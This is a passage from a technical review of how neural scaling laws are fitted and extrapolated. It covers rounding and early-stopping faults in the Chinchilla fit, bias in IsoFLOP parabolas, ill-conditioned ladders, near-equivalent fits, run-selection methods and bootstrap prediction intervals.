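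In the last column, restoring β makes the disagreement slightly worse. The unrounded law from 2022 closely matched the refit within the range of the data but fell 0.09 below it at 300 times Chinchilla's compute. According to the printed law, a run would need only about a fortieth of that compute to reach a loss of 1.87. Restoring β also lowers the recommended ratio at Chinchilla's budget from 93 tokens per parameter to about 63, still three times the ratio DeepMind used.

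Other researchers had built on the published constants. Besiroglu and colleagues list studies of the cost of running models and of the carbon emitted in training, a popular essay on running out of training data, and several pieces of Epoch AI's own work. Of these, the essay's argument is the most vulnerable to errors in the constants. Under the published law, limited data adds 0.16 to Chinchilla's loss and limited model size adds 0.08, so data looks like the main constraint. Under the refitted law, each adds about 0.08.

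### Checking the recovered data

Shape of Code's blog post *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) checked the replication's data against a separate extraction from the original PDF. The compute values agreed with Besiroglu and colleagues' to five decimal places, but the model sizes differed by about 10%. The model-size axis had no tick marks, so Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated its scale from the position of the text labels, while the blog's author used a dashed line that appeared to mark 40 billion parameters.

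Refitting with the new sizes changed A from 514.0 to 548.5 and B from 2,115.2 to 2,113.2. The floor and both exponents stayed the same to two decimals. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that misreading the scale of a logarithmic axis replaces every model size N with a multiple of N^s, which divides the fitted α by s. Here s is about 0.988, so α changes by only about 1%.

The correction itself then largely disappeared. Besiroglu replied that the dashed line was probably at 39.5 or 39.6 billion, and Shape of Code later used a second plot to place it at 39.554 billion. The replication's original axis implies the same figure. Its marks for successive powers of ten are 97.42 units apart, and the dashed line is 39.24 units from the 100-billion mark, which puts it at

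100 billion × 10^(−39.24/97.42) ≈ 39.55 billion.

The post still lists the constants from the supposed correction, but the first extraction seems to have been right. The extraction's main weaknesses are the coarse colour scale and the missing runs. These probably didn't cause the disagreement with Hoffmann and colleagues, since the replicators reproduced their law from the same data once they copied their mistake.

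### Disclosures that would have exposed the fault

If the Chinchilla paper had included a table with the size, token count and final loss of each run, readers could have refitted the law in an afternoon and found constants that gave a lower value of the fitting criterion. If it had also reported the criterion's final value and stated whether this was a sum or an average, they could have compared the two fits immediately.

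Readers could have found the cause from the fitting code, even without the data, because the code would have shown both the averaging and the default stopping thresholds. Hoffmann and colleagues could also have tested for early stopping by multiplying the criterion by 1,000 and running the search again. Multiplying doesn't move the lowest point, so if the fitted constants change, the first search had not finished.

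Reporting more digits would have been enough to fix the rounding problem. An error of ε in β changes the data term by a fraction of about ε·ln D, and ln D is about 28 at a trillion tokens. Rounding β to two decimals can therefore change the term by up to 14%, and rounding it to four decimals by up to 0.14%. Even the replication's first version gave β as 0.37 and B as 2,085.43, and using those printed values makes its data term 10% too small at 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI's web page gives the exponents to four decimals.

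Later studies guard against a bad search in different ways. Choshen and colleagues found that an L-BFGS solver often failed to converge, so they switched to a least-squares routine, which gave similar results. Bryant and Liu discard any search that fails to converge, but this might not catch the Chinchilla fault, because an optimiser that meets its threshold too early still reports success. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) repeats the whole grid of starting points for each of 1,000 resampled datasets, so a poor starting point is less likely to distort its error bars.

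The combination that misled Hoffmann and colleagues, an averaged criterion with SciPy's default settings, is still in use. Mlodozeniec and Frei describe it as common practice and used it to test how well the standard method works. They also developed a search that provably finds the criterion's minimum. On four published ladders, including the recovered Chinchilla data, the standard method with 3,125 starting points ended between 2% and 180% above that minimum.

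## Fitting a parabola at each compute budget

Many laboratories avoid the five-constant search by using the second of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods, called IsoFLOP because it compares models trained with the same number of FLOP. Every fit in this method has an exact solution, but the method has its own errors, some of which appear even in data without noise.

### From training runs to a line of minima

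The method has three steps:

1. Choose several compute budgets. At each one, train models of different sizes, and give each model the number of tokens that uses up the budget, D = C/(6N).
2. At each budget, fit a parabola to the losses, L = p·(log N)² + q·log N + r. Its lowest point, at log N = −q/(2p), is the estimate of the best model size.
3. Plot the logarithm of the best size against the logarithm of compute, and fit a straight line. Its slope is the exponent for model size. Extend the line to the budget of the planned run.

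The losses at each budget form a U, because a very small model has too few parameters and a very large one is trained on too few tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine budgets from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP and models of up to 16 billion parameters. Their slope was 0.49, with an 80% interval of 0.462 to 0.534.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft, Amazon and Waymo among the method's users. The method needs no optimiser that could stop too early, and a reader can see on the plot whether each budget has a clear minimum. The runs at each budget also cover many ratios of tokens to parameters, so, as Kricheli and colleagues point out, they provide the information that a ladder with a single ratio lacks.

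The method fits three constants per budget and two more for the line. With nine budgets that makes 29, compared with five for the Chinchilla formula. Czech and colleagues simulated noisy runs under conditions that suit the parabola perfectly, and the variance of its exponent was still about eight times that of a five-constant fit. An analyst would need roughly eight times as many runs to make up the difference. Some studies have very few runs. *Scaling Collider Event Generation with Residual-Quantized Tokens* (2026), on models that simulate particle collisions, takes its points from the training curves of 18 runs and accepts budgets with only four points, one more than the parabola has constants.

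### Why the lowest point moves

The true curve at a fixed budget is a parabola only approximately. Let N\* and D\* be the best model size and token count, and let w = ln(N/N\*), so that w is zero at the minimum. The Chinchilla formula then becomes

L = E + K·(e^(−αw)/α + e^(βw)/β),

where K = α·A/N\*^α. A larger budget makes K smaller, which flattens the curve without otherwise changing its shape. Near the minimum,

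L ≈ constant + K·(α+β)·(w²/2 + (β−α)·w³/6).

The w² term is a parabola. The w³ term makes the curve lopsided unless α and β are equal. With the published Chinchilla constants α is larger, so the loss rises faster towards small models than towards large ones, and the best-fitting parabola has its lowest point too far towards large models. For 15 sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from N\*/k to k·N\*, the shift is about

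ln(N_fit/N\*) ≈ 0.114·(α−β)·(ln k)².

This is 0.003 for k = 2 and 0.05 for k = 16. It does not depend on K, so the shift is the same at every budget. Adding the same amount to every log N\* leaves the line's slope correct but makes its intercept wrong.

Czech and colleagues confirmed this with simulated runs that lay exactly on the published Chinchilla curve, at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP. The slope came out exactly right. The intercept of the line for token counts was off by 0.3% when the sizes ranged from half to twice the best one, and by 4.1% when they ranged from one-sixteenth to 16 times the best one. The intercept is a logarithm, so its error differs slightly from the error in the token counts themselves, which an earlier web version, Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, gives as 0.3% and 5.1%.

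### Grids that miss the minimum

These simulations centred every grid on the true minimum, which an experimenter does not know in advance. If the centre is wrong by the same factor at every budget, the lowest points again all shift equally and the slope is unaffected. If the factor changes with the budget, the slope is wrong too.

Suppose that α and β are both 0.31 and that the grids are narrow. If a grid is centred on three times the best token count, the fitted parabola's lowest point falls at a token count about 4% too high. If the centre is correct at 10^17 FLOP but drifts to three times the best token count at 10^21, the fitted exponent for tokens is about 0.504 instead of 0.5. The token count forecast for 10^24 FLOP is then 6% too high, and each further tenfold increase in compute adds about 1% to the error.

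The errors are larger when the exponents differ. Open Athena's simulations give these errors in the token count predicted for 10^24 FLOP, which is 1,000 times the largest budget in the fit:

| Grid | Centred, Chinchilla constants | Centred, α three times β | Drifting, Chinchilla constants | Drifting, α three times β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 times | −0.3% | −1.7% | +11.6% | +34.6% |
| ±4 times | −1.3% | −6.5% | +9.8% | +30.0% |
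| ±8 times | −2.9% | −13.9% | +6.9% | +23.0% |
| ±16 times | −5.1% | −23.1% | +3.1% | +14.0% |

Narrow grids reduce the error from lopsided curves, but they increase the error from poor centring and are more sensitive to noise. Under the Chinchilla constants, a model twice the best size has a loss only about 0.03 above the minimum at Hoffmann and colleagues' smallest budget, and about 0.012 above it at their largest. Random errors of 0.01 in the loss could easily hide the minimum of a narrow grid at the largest budget.

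Czech and colleagues judged by eye that the grids in the published plots for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and a DeepSeek model were off-centre by amounts that varied with the budget. A clearer case is *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), on models that generate the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Its small models performed almost as well as the best ones, so most of the left side of the U was missing, but the study still fitted parabolas and extracted a best size.

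### The Llama 3 forecast

Meta used this method to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes fitting parabolas at budgets from 6×10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and a power law through their lowest points. Extrapolating the law to 3.8×10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times the largest budget in the fit, gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters. The printed coefficient of 0.29 and exponent of 0.53 give only about 10.5 trillion tokens, so readers cannot reproduce the forecast from the rounded constants in the text. An exponent of 0.537, which Czech and colleagues cite, gives 15.8 trillion.

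Czech and colleagues recovered the individual losses from the paper's figure and fitted them in several ways. Their parabolas gave an exponent of 0.5368, which suggests that they had recovered the data accurately. The parabolas also gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than a five-constant fit to the same points. Under the five-constant fit, the best model would have had roughly 600 billion parameters and been trained on 10 trillion tokens.

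To price the error, they calculated the smaller budget that would have reached the same loss with the best split. The difference was 6.5% of the compute. A 60% error in tokens costs so little because the curve is flat near its minimum. If the token count is wrong by a factor of e^w, the wasted share of compute is about

(α+β)·w²/2,

which is about 7% for a 60% error under the Chinchilla constants. A 5% error, as in the noise-free simulation with the widest grid, wastes less than 0.1%. Meta's researchers had noticed that their curves became flatter at larger budgets, and concluded that the exact split mattered little.

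Czech and colleagues estimate that the waste cost $1.4 million (90% interval $412,000 to $2.9 million), assuming $2 per hour for each H100 chip. Their estimate is probably too low because it implies that each chip performed about 980 trillion operations per second, whereas Meta reports 380 to 430 trillion. At 400 trillion, the same 6.5% waste would cost about $3.4 million.

The lopsided curve explains little of this waste, so most of the Llama 3 discrepancy must come from something else in the actual runs. When Czech and colleagues simulated Llama 3 with narrow grids that drifted to three times the best token count, only 0.2% of the budget was wasted, because the two exponents are nearly equal. The same sampling faults wasted 8.0% for an audio and text model and 10.1% for a multimodal one, where the exponents differ much more.

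Czech and colleagues removed isolated outliers and points far to one side of a budget's minimum, then dropped budgets whose curvature was not clearly positive. After this filtering, the parabolas and the five-constant fit recommended almost the same split, and the waste nearly disappeared. A laboratory could therefore keep the parabolas and discard the budgets that do not show a clear minimum. Filtering worked less well on the Chinchilla data, where it cut the estimated waste from 37.9% to 12.5%.

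The 6.5% also assumes that the five-constant fit is correct. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that such fits to the Llama 3 runs are ambiguous, and Meta never trained the larger model that would settle the question. Even if the parabolas were wrong, their error led to a smaller model, which takes less compute to run.

Accurately predicting the loss of a single larger run also doesn't show that a fit has found the best model size. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), which studies models whose units communicate in discrete pulses, used the IsoFLOP method at four compute budgets and then trained one model with ten times the compute of the largest. The predicted loss was 2.74 and the measured loss was 2.76. But under the Chinchilla constants, a 60% error in the token count raises the reducible loss by only about 1%, so a model of the wrong size could also have come close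 to the predicted loss.

### Searching two dimensions instead of five

Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the full Chinchilla formula, but with an easier search. Once α and β have fixed values, N^−α and D^−β are known numbers for every run, and

L = E + A·N^−α + B·D^−β

is linear in E, A and B. Non-negative least squares, which is ordinary least squares with negative coefficients ruled out, then finds the best three values exactly. The computer tries a grid of 32 values for each exponent, solves for the other constants at every pair, and refines the best pair with a search in two dimensions. The grid has 1,024 pairs. Spread over all five constants, the same number of starting points would allow only four values for each.

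This technique is called variable projection. O'Leary and Rust, in *Variable Projection for Nonlinear Least Squares Problems*, credit it to Golub and Pereyra (1973) and consider its main advantage a better chance of finding the lowest minimum instead of a local one. It also makes the search less likely to stop early in a shallow valley, which happened in the original Chinchilla search. In one simulated example with five dimensions, the criterion's steepest curvature was about 350 billion times its shallowest. Reducing the search to two dimensions lowered that ratio to 11.

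Czech and colleagues tested the methods on noisy simulated runs with drifting grids and α set to three times β. The largest error in the exponent for model size was 716% for the parabolas, 44% for Hoffmann and colleagues' five-constant method and 34% for variable projection. These worst cases are extreme because the noise was mostly higher than in real experiments. Variable projection and the five-constant method were typically about equally accurate.

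The case against the five-constant search is weaker in the later paper than in the web version. In the web version, its estimates of α were off by up to 5% even on noise-free data, but in the later paper its errors were around 0.00001%. Variable projection is simpler and harder to misuse than a carefully run five-constant search, but it isn't much more accurate.

The method also does not apply directly to the Huber loss on logarithms, the criterion that most scaling studies use. Even with the exponents fixed, ln(E + A·N^−α + B·D^−β) is not linear in E, A and B, so least squares cannot solve for them in one step. Another routine could search for them at each pair of exponents, but that would lose the exact solution that makes the method attractive.

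A Huber loss on the raw losses is easier to minimize, because with fixed exponents it has no false minima. *Disciplined Nonlinear Programming* (2026) shows how a Huber loss limits the effect of outliers on a similar curve, an exponential decay towards a constant. Outliers pulled the least-squares estimate of the decay rate down to 0.20, while the Huber fit gave 0.33 and stayed close to the true curve. Open Athena's *vpnls* package now offers a Huber loss as well as squared error.

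The choice of criterion has a modest effect on fits to the Chinchilla data. Czech and colleagues fitted 217 of the runs by squared error and obtained an exponent for model size of 0.567 using raw losses and 0.557 using their logarithms. Over a thousandfold extrapolation, that difference changes the recommended size by about 7%. They defend using raw losses because the scatter in six real experiments showed no strong tendency to vary with the budget. Because they used squared error, they removed outliers before most of their fits to real data.

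## When very different curves fit the data equally well

Even when a search finds the best-fitting curve, the forecast can remain uncertain, because other curves may fit almost as well and extrapolate very differently. One cause is that the runs cannot separate the effects of two of the formula's constants. Another is the formula itself, because a change in its exponent can offset a change in its floor even when the runs are well spread.

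### Runs at a single ratio of tokens to parameters

Suppose every run uses k tokens per parameter, so that D = kN. The Chinchilla formula becomes

L = E + A·N^−α + B·k^−β·N^−β.

If α and β are equal, the two penalties merge into one, as in the earlier example with 20 tokens per parameter:

L = E + (A + B·k^−α)·N^−α.

Runs at ratio k determine only the sum in brackets, so no measurement at that ratio can distinguish between two extremes. If B is zero, extra data never helps a model of fixed size. If A is zero, only data matters, and with α = 0.3, ten times the data would halve the reducible loss.

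Unequal exponents help very little if they are as close as the published Chinchilla values, 0.34 and 0.28. At 20 tokens per parameter, the published law gives almost the same losses as a curve with a single penalty:

L = 1.698 + 1.788·(N/10^8)^−0.307.

The two curves agree at 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, and between those sizes they differ by less than 0.0003. Seed noise of 0.002 would hide the difference. Three constants describe such a ladder as well as five, and Kricheli and colleagues recommend reporting only those three when every run has the same ratio.

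### How the weakness grows as the exponents converge

The condition number measures how unevenly the data constrain the constants. Moving the constants a small, fixed distance from their best-fit values increases the squared misfit by an amount that depends on the direction. The condition number is the largest such increase divided by the smallest. Because the squared misfit grows with the square of the distance, a condition number of 100 means that the constants can move ten times as far in the direction that worsens the fit slowest as in the direction that worsens it fastest, for the same loss of fit. Random errors are also ten times as large in the slowest direction.

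To find the weak direction on a single-ratio ladder, raise A by a small amount t and lower B by t·k^β. The predicted loss then changes by

t·(N^−α − N^−β) ≈ −t·(α − β)·N^−α·ln N.

The change is proportional to the gap between the exponents, and the squared misfit is proportional to the square of the gap. Halving the gap therefore roughly quadruples the condition number. Kricheli and colleagues prove this inverse-square growth for four scaling formulas. It also occurs with other smooth fitting criteria, provided they give every run some weight.

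With the published Chinchilla exponents and the 14 model sizes tested, the condition number for A and B alone is between 1,000 and 10,000. Epoch AI's refitted exponents differ by only 0.018, compared with 0.06 for the published ones, so by the inverse-square rule the condition number would be about 11 times higher. When the fit also estimates the floor and both exponents, the margin of error for A is about 10,000 times as wide as that for the combined coefficient.

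### A check before training

Using several ratios separates the two penalties, because k^−β then varies between runs. Kricheli and colleagues turn this into a test that needs only the planned ratios and a rough value of β. The analyst calculates k^−β for each ratio and checks that the variance of these numbers is at least

(1 + average of k^−2β)² / κ,

where κ is the highest acceptable condition number for A and B. The test assumes that the ladder has the same model sizes at every ratio. With β = 0.28 and κ = 100, three designs compare as follows:

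| Tokens per parameter | Variance | Required variance | Result | Exact condition number, ten small model sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 400 | 0.0151 | 0.0123 | Pass | 27 |
| 20 and 100 | 0.0061 | 0.0128 | Fail | 80 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.0329 | 0.0290 | Pass | 148 |

The test gets two of these three designs wrong because it treats the exponents as almost equal. Across 432 two-ratio designs, the exact condition number ranged from 0.06 to 3.4 times the approximation. The test is useful for quick screening, but an analyst can also calculate the exact number before training, using the planned model sizes, planned token counts and assumed exponents. Kricheli and colleagues base the final decision on the exact number.

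Of 24 published designs, 11 pass the quick test at κ = 100, including Hoffmann and colleagues' design. It has 151 ratios, from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, and its variance is 5.6 times the requirement. The ladder for the OLMo open models uses four ratios from 20 to 200, and its variance is only 47% of the requirement. The test covers only the constants A and B. With ratios of 20 and 400, the condition number for all five constants is still many orders of magnitude above 100.

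### What varied ratios gained in practice

Kricheli and colleagues trained two sets of language models, about 1,900 in all, with 5 million to 77 million parameters. The narrow set used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The wide set crossed 10 model sizes with 12 dataset sizes, so its ratios ran from below 1 to about 55. The team fitted four formulas to each set and used the fits to predict held-out runs with larger models or more data. The wide-set fits had the lower error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. Their average R² on the held-out runs was 0.93, against 0.84 for the narrow-set fits, even though the narrow-set fits more closely matched the runs they were fitted to.

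The 1,500 comparisons provide much less evidence than 1,500 independent ones would. They consist of 50 combinations of text dataset, formula and training epoch, each fitted with 30 optimiser seeds to the same trained models. The grid had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations. Poor conditioning does not explain all of the grid's advantage. With Kaplan's formula, the narrow set's data determined the forecast about as precisely as with the Chinchilla formula, so the poor predictions came mainly from bias.

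Other comparisons in the same study show smaller gains. When both designs had the same number of runs and the narrow one failed the test, the varied design won 69% of the time with the Chinchilla formula, and 57% and 81% of the time with two other formulas. In a preliminary experiment at 10 to 15 tokens per parameter, a range closer to common practice, it won 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be due to chance. In public data from nine other studies, varied subsets won only about half the time at κ = 100.

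When the exponents are equal, one ratio cannot separate A from B, and the proof of this holds at any model size. The evidence for better predictions comes mainly from very small models, one architecture and one training recipe, so the benefit for a frontier developer's ladder is unknown.

The consequences are clearest when dividing a compute budget. On Wikipedia text, the exponent relating the best model size to compute was 0.36 in one Chinchilla fit to the narrow set and 0.68 in the corresponding fit to the grid. With a thousand times more compute, the best model would be 12 times larger under the first fit and 110 times larger under the second. The estimate from the grid is also doubtful, because that fit's loss floor was zero, the lowest value allowed.

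### Near-equivalent fits on four published ladders

Hoffmann and colleagues' design easily passes the ratio test, yet Mlodozeniec and Frei found very different curves with similar scores for runs from that study. Statisticians call a collection of such curves a Rashomon set. Mlodozeniec and Frei also found such curves for three other ladders, which are Meta's for Llama 3, Marin's, and the Apple ladder that Krajewski and colleagues built. Each has between 81 and 149 runs.

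On each ladder, Mlodozeniec and Frei first ran the standard search from 3,125 starting points and recorded the criterion value it reached. They then searched for other constants that scored at least as well, and kept the two curves that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest training compute. The compute needed to reach a target loss differed between the two curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder.

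These factors correspond to modest differences in loss. Under the published Chinchilla constants, using 14 times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by about 0.08, and using 146 times lowers it by about 0.13. The chosen forecast can also still be accurate when the range is wide. Marin's registered forecast, at nearly the same extrapolation factor, missed the final loss by only 0.2%. The wide range means the fitting criterion alone gave little reason to prefer the successful curve to the alternatives.

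Some of the disagreement comes from poor optimisation. The worst of the standard fits had a criterion 180% above the minimum, and many curves can match a score that poor. A denser grid of starting points usually gave a better fit and narrowed the range.

Mlodozeniec and Frei built an artificial example showing that a better optimiser cannot always determine the forecast. They generated ten losses between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP from a power law whose exponent falls from 0.47 to 0.33 partway through, and added 2% noise. They then fitted a single power law with a floor, starting one search near each exponent. The two fits' scores on the fitting criterion differed by less than 0.12%, and both were within 1% of the best possible score. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6. A gap this large is not typical,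 because the example was deliberately difficult and its noise is far greater than the seed noise Porian and colleagues assumed.

### Ruling out whole regions of curves

An ordinary search tests one set of constants at a time, so it cannot prove that no better set exists. Mlodozeniec and Frei use branch and bound, a method that can eliminate a whole region of constants with one calculation. For a curve fitted against compute, it works as follows:

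1. Rewrite the curve as L = E + K·r^s. Here K is the reducible loss of the smallest run, r is e^−α, and s is the natural logarithm of a run's compute divided by that of the smallest run. Raising E, K or r can now only raise the predicted loss of a run in the ladder, never lower it.
2. Take a box of possible constants, with a lowest and a highest value for each. The lowest corner gives the lowest prediction for every run, and the highest corner gives the highest. Every curve in the box lies between them.
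3. Compare each observed loss with this interval. If the loss lies outside, the distance to the nearer end is an error that no curve in the box can avoid. Applying the Huber loss to these unavoidable errors and averaging them gives a lower bound on the criterion for the whole box.
4. Test actual curves from the box and remember the best one found so far. Discard every box whose lower bound is no better than that curve's score.
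5. Split the remaining box with the lowest bound in two along its widest side, and repeat. Stop when the best curve's score is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest remaining bound.

For example, suppose a run has a loss of 2.50 and every curve in a box predicts between 2.60 and 2.80. The smallest error in log loss is ln(2.60/2.50), or about 0.039, and its Huber penalty with δ = 0.001 is about 0.000039. If every run has an error at least that large, the criterion cannot be below 0.000039 anywhere in the box. A single curve with a criterion of 0.000008, similar to the Chinchilla fit described earlier, then eliminates the whole box.

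A second version of the search finds the range of forecasts. It starts with the boxes that allow the highest prediction at the target scale and discards any that cannot contain a near-best curve. It stops when the remaining box with the highest possible prediction contains only curves that are near-best, within a small tolerance. That prediction is the upper limit, and the same procedure in reverse gives the lower limit. In the artificial example, every fit within 1% of the best predicts a loss between 0.120 and 0.239 at the target scale.

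The guarantee applies only to one formula, one criterion and constants inside the initial box. In the worst case, halving the tolerance multiplies the computation by eight for a curve with three constants and by 32 for one with five. Calculating the range for the artificial example took about two minutes on 60 processor cores. For the five-constant formula, the method could find near-optimal fits to all four published ladders, but certifying the range of forecasts took too much computation. The 14-fold to 146-fold ranges therefore come from an ordinary local search, which may have missed more extreme curves.

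### Why the range is not a probability interval

A range of near-equivalent fits has no stated probability of containing the result. Its width depends on the tolerance, which the analyst chooses. A probability interval instead takes its width from the noise and the number of runs. With least squares and normal errors, a standard 95% interval for the fitted curve at one point includes roughly the following curves:

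| Runs | Constants | Largest excess over the minimum sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 80% |
| 123 | 5 | 3% |

This is only a rough guide to fits that use the Huber loss, but it suggests that a 1% tolerance is far too strict for the ten artificial points. Noise alone would allow a wider range than the certified one. But with a ladder of 81 or more runs, the data would be strong evidence against a curve whose fitting loss is 180% above the minimum.

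Mlodozeniec and Frei also treat the measured losses as fixed, so their range leaves out the variation between random seeds. Repeating the ladder of training runs with new seeds would shift the best curve together with the curves that fit almost as well.

The formula can also be wrong. If the power law that generated the artificial data continues to the target scale, the loss there is about 0.045, far below the certified range of 0.120 to 0.239. The fitted formula has one exponent and a floor, so the fit represents the change of slope as the approach to a floor. Every near-best fit has this error, so the fact that they all predict a loss above 0.12 is not evidence that the loss will level off there.

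### Choosing the next run to narrow the forecast

If several curves remain possible, a developer can choose the next run to distinguish between them. For A and B, that means adding runs at a token-to-parameter ratio far from those already used. Kricheli and colleagues suggest dividing the runs evenly between two ratios, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter, with model sizes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Ratios in between reduce the variance that the test measures. However, training a model of the same size at the higher ratio takes 20 times the compute, because it uses 20 times the data.

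*Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice for any scaling formula. Its method, SL², begins with the cheapest runs, about 2.5 for each constant in the formula. It fits the curve from 64 starting points and keeps the distinct, plausible fits. It then splits the uncertainty at the target scale into the variance around each fit and the variance between the fits' predictions.

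Suppose two equally plausible fits predict losses of 1.80 and 1.90 for the planned model. Each is 0.05 from their average, so the variance between them is 0.0025. A small run for which they predict 2.40 and 2.46 can distinguish them if the noise is well below 0.06, but one for which both predict 2.40 cannot. For every available run, SL² estimates how much the result would reduce the two variances together and divides this by the run's cost raised to the power 0.4. A run that costs 100 times as much needs an estimated reduction about 6.3 times as large to score as high. The method selects the run with the highest score, adds its result and fits the curve again.

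Li and colleagues tested SL² on 65 scaling laws in eight tasks, including the choice of learning rate, vocabulary size and data mixture. The runs already existed, but each result became available to a method only after the run's resource use was deducted from that method's budget. The following figures are R² on resource-intensive held-out runs, averaged across tasks. A negative R² means that the predictions were less accurate than using the average result for every run.

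| How runs were chosen | R² at the smallest budget | R² at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest first | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| At random | −0.46 | 0.34 |
| To determine the constants (D-optimal) | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| To narrow the forecast around one fit (V-optimal) | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| SL² | 0.27 | 0.79 |

Budgets ranged from 1% to 10% of the cost of all the available runs, except in two tasks where every run had a similar cost, for which they ranged from 20% to 50%. At the largest budget, SL² matched or beat every alternative on all eight tasks. Most of the improvement came from choosing runs to improve the forecast instead of the estimates of the constants, since the V-optimal method also does this and did almost as well while considering only one fit. In SL²'s score, uncertainty within each fit was more useful than disagreement between fits, which mattered mostly when the budget was small.

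Fitting all the available runs gave an average R² of only 0.71, less than SL² achieved with a fraction of them. Li and colleagues explain that when the formula is not exactly right, more small runs can pull the curve away from the trend at large scale. Fitting only the half of the runs that used the most compute gave 0.61, so dropping the low-compute runs did not produce the same gain as SL².

The averages hide some poor forecasts. On the task of predicting loss from learning rate and batch size, SL² reached an R² of only 0.22 at its largest budget. It also plans only one run ahead and relies on the chosen formula to predict which run will be informative. If the trend changes abruptly beyond the runs the budget allows and the formula has no term for such a change, SL² may narrow the forecast around the wrong value.

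## Error bars on an extrapolation

A prediction interval comes with a stated probability, unlike a range of near-equivalent fits. If an analyst repeated the whole exercise many times, a 95% prediction interval should contain the new run's result about 95% of the time. A textbook formula gives this interval for a straight line, but its assumptions often fail in long extrapolations. For other curves, most analysts use the bootstrap, and researchers have recently proposed two alternatives.

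### The formula for a straight line

Suppose an analyst fits a line to n runs by least squares, with x and y usually on logarithmic scales. The standard error of the prediction for a new run at x\* is

s·√(1 + 1/n + (x\* − x̄)²/Sxx).

Here s measures the scatter of the runs around the line. It equals √(SSR/(n − 2)), where SSR is the sum of squared residuals. x̄ is the average of the x values, and Sxx is the sum of their squared deviations from that average.

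The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of the new run, which would remain even if the analyst knew the line exactly. The 1/n accounts for uncertainty in the line's height at the centre of the data. The last term accounts for uncertainty in the slope. An error in the slope shifts the line in proportion to the distance from the centre, so this term grows with the square of that distance. Spreading the runs over a wider range increases Sxx and makes the slope more certain.

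For a 95% interval, the analyst multiplies the standard error by a value from Student's t distribution, which allows for s being an estimate too. With many runs this value is about 1.96. Five runs leave three degrees of freedom, and the value rises to 3.18. For runs at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average is 2 and Sxx is 10:

| x\* | New run | Height | Slope | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (centre) | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.5s |
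| 4 (largest run) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.0s |
| 7 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.1s |
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 8.8s |

Training two runs at each scale instead of one would cut the half-width at x = 7 from 6.1s to 3.5s, partly because the t value falls to 2.31.

The earlier five-point example used the same x values. Its scatter is 0.37 log10 units, so the least-squares forecast of −6.6 at x = 8 has a 95% interval from −9.1 to −4.1. The error rates at the two ends differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The 25-fold disagreement between least squares and least absolute deviations is well within that range.

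The formula assumes independent, normally distributed errors of equal size and a trend that stays straight up to x\*. Zhao and Ren draw a similar widening band for the reducible loss and note that it holds only for a fixed floor and a correct power law. Estimating the floor adds a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the largest run's loss in the earlier three-point example comes out 0.01 too high. The forecast at 1,000 times that run's scale moves by about 0.006 if the analyst knows the floor and fits a line to the logarithm of the reducible loss, but by 0.043 if the analyst has to estimate the floor too.

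### The bootstrap

A curve with a floor has no exact formula of this kind. The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by refitting the curve to resampled copies of the data:

1. Draw n runs at random from the n in the ladder, returning each one before drawing the next. Some runs appear several times, and about a third do not appear at all.
2. Fit the curve to this sample and record its forecast at the target scale.
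3. Repeat the first two steps a thousand times or more.
4. Sort the forecasts and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining ones span the 95% interval.

Each refit needs a complete search. Starting every refit from the single converged fit reproduces Chinchilla's implausibly narrow interval, according to *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026).

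With few runs, the bootstrap interval can be too narrow even when every search succeeds. In the five-point example, a third of the resamples leave out the odd fifth run and predict exactly −8. The bootstrap interval is about −8.0 to −4.9, 60% as wide as the formula's. Part of the difference arises because the refitted lines do not include the scatter of a new run. The analyst can include it by adding a randomly chosen residual to each forecast. But even without that scatter, the formula's interval is −8.9 to −4.3, which is still wider than the bootstrap's.

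Three points are too few for a useful bootstrap. Two-thirds of the resamples contain only two of the three runs, so the fitted line passes exactly through both. One resample in nine is a single run repeated three times, which does not determine a line. The procedure can produce only four different lines, however many resamples the analyst draws.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* when they measured how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as a model sees more of the preceding text. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they trusted only the first three points, and they call a bootstrap from three points "essentially degenerate". They estimated the exponent, 0.265, from those three points but its error, 0.016, from the first four. They say this error reflects the choice of points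 and is not purely statistical noise. For another exponent, fitted to six points, the bootstrap gave an error of 0.16 and the usual formula for a slope's error gave 0.13. With 15 points, both gave 0.06.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* uses the wild bootstrap, a variant that keeps every run, including the largest, in every refit. It flips the sign of each residual at random, adds the residuals back to the fitted curve and fits again. The method depends on the residuals being about as large as the real errors, but a flexible curve fitted to a few points leaves residuals that are too small. With five runs and three fitted constants, the squared residuals average only about 40% of the true error variance.

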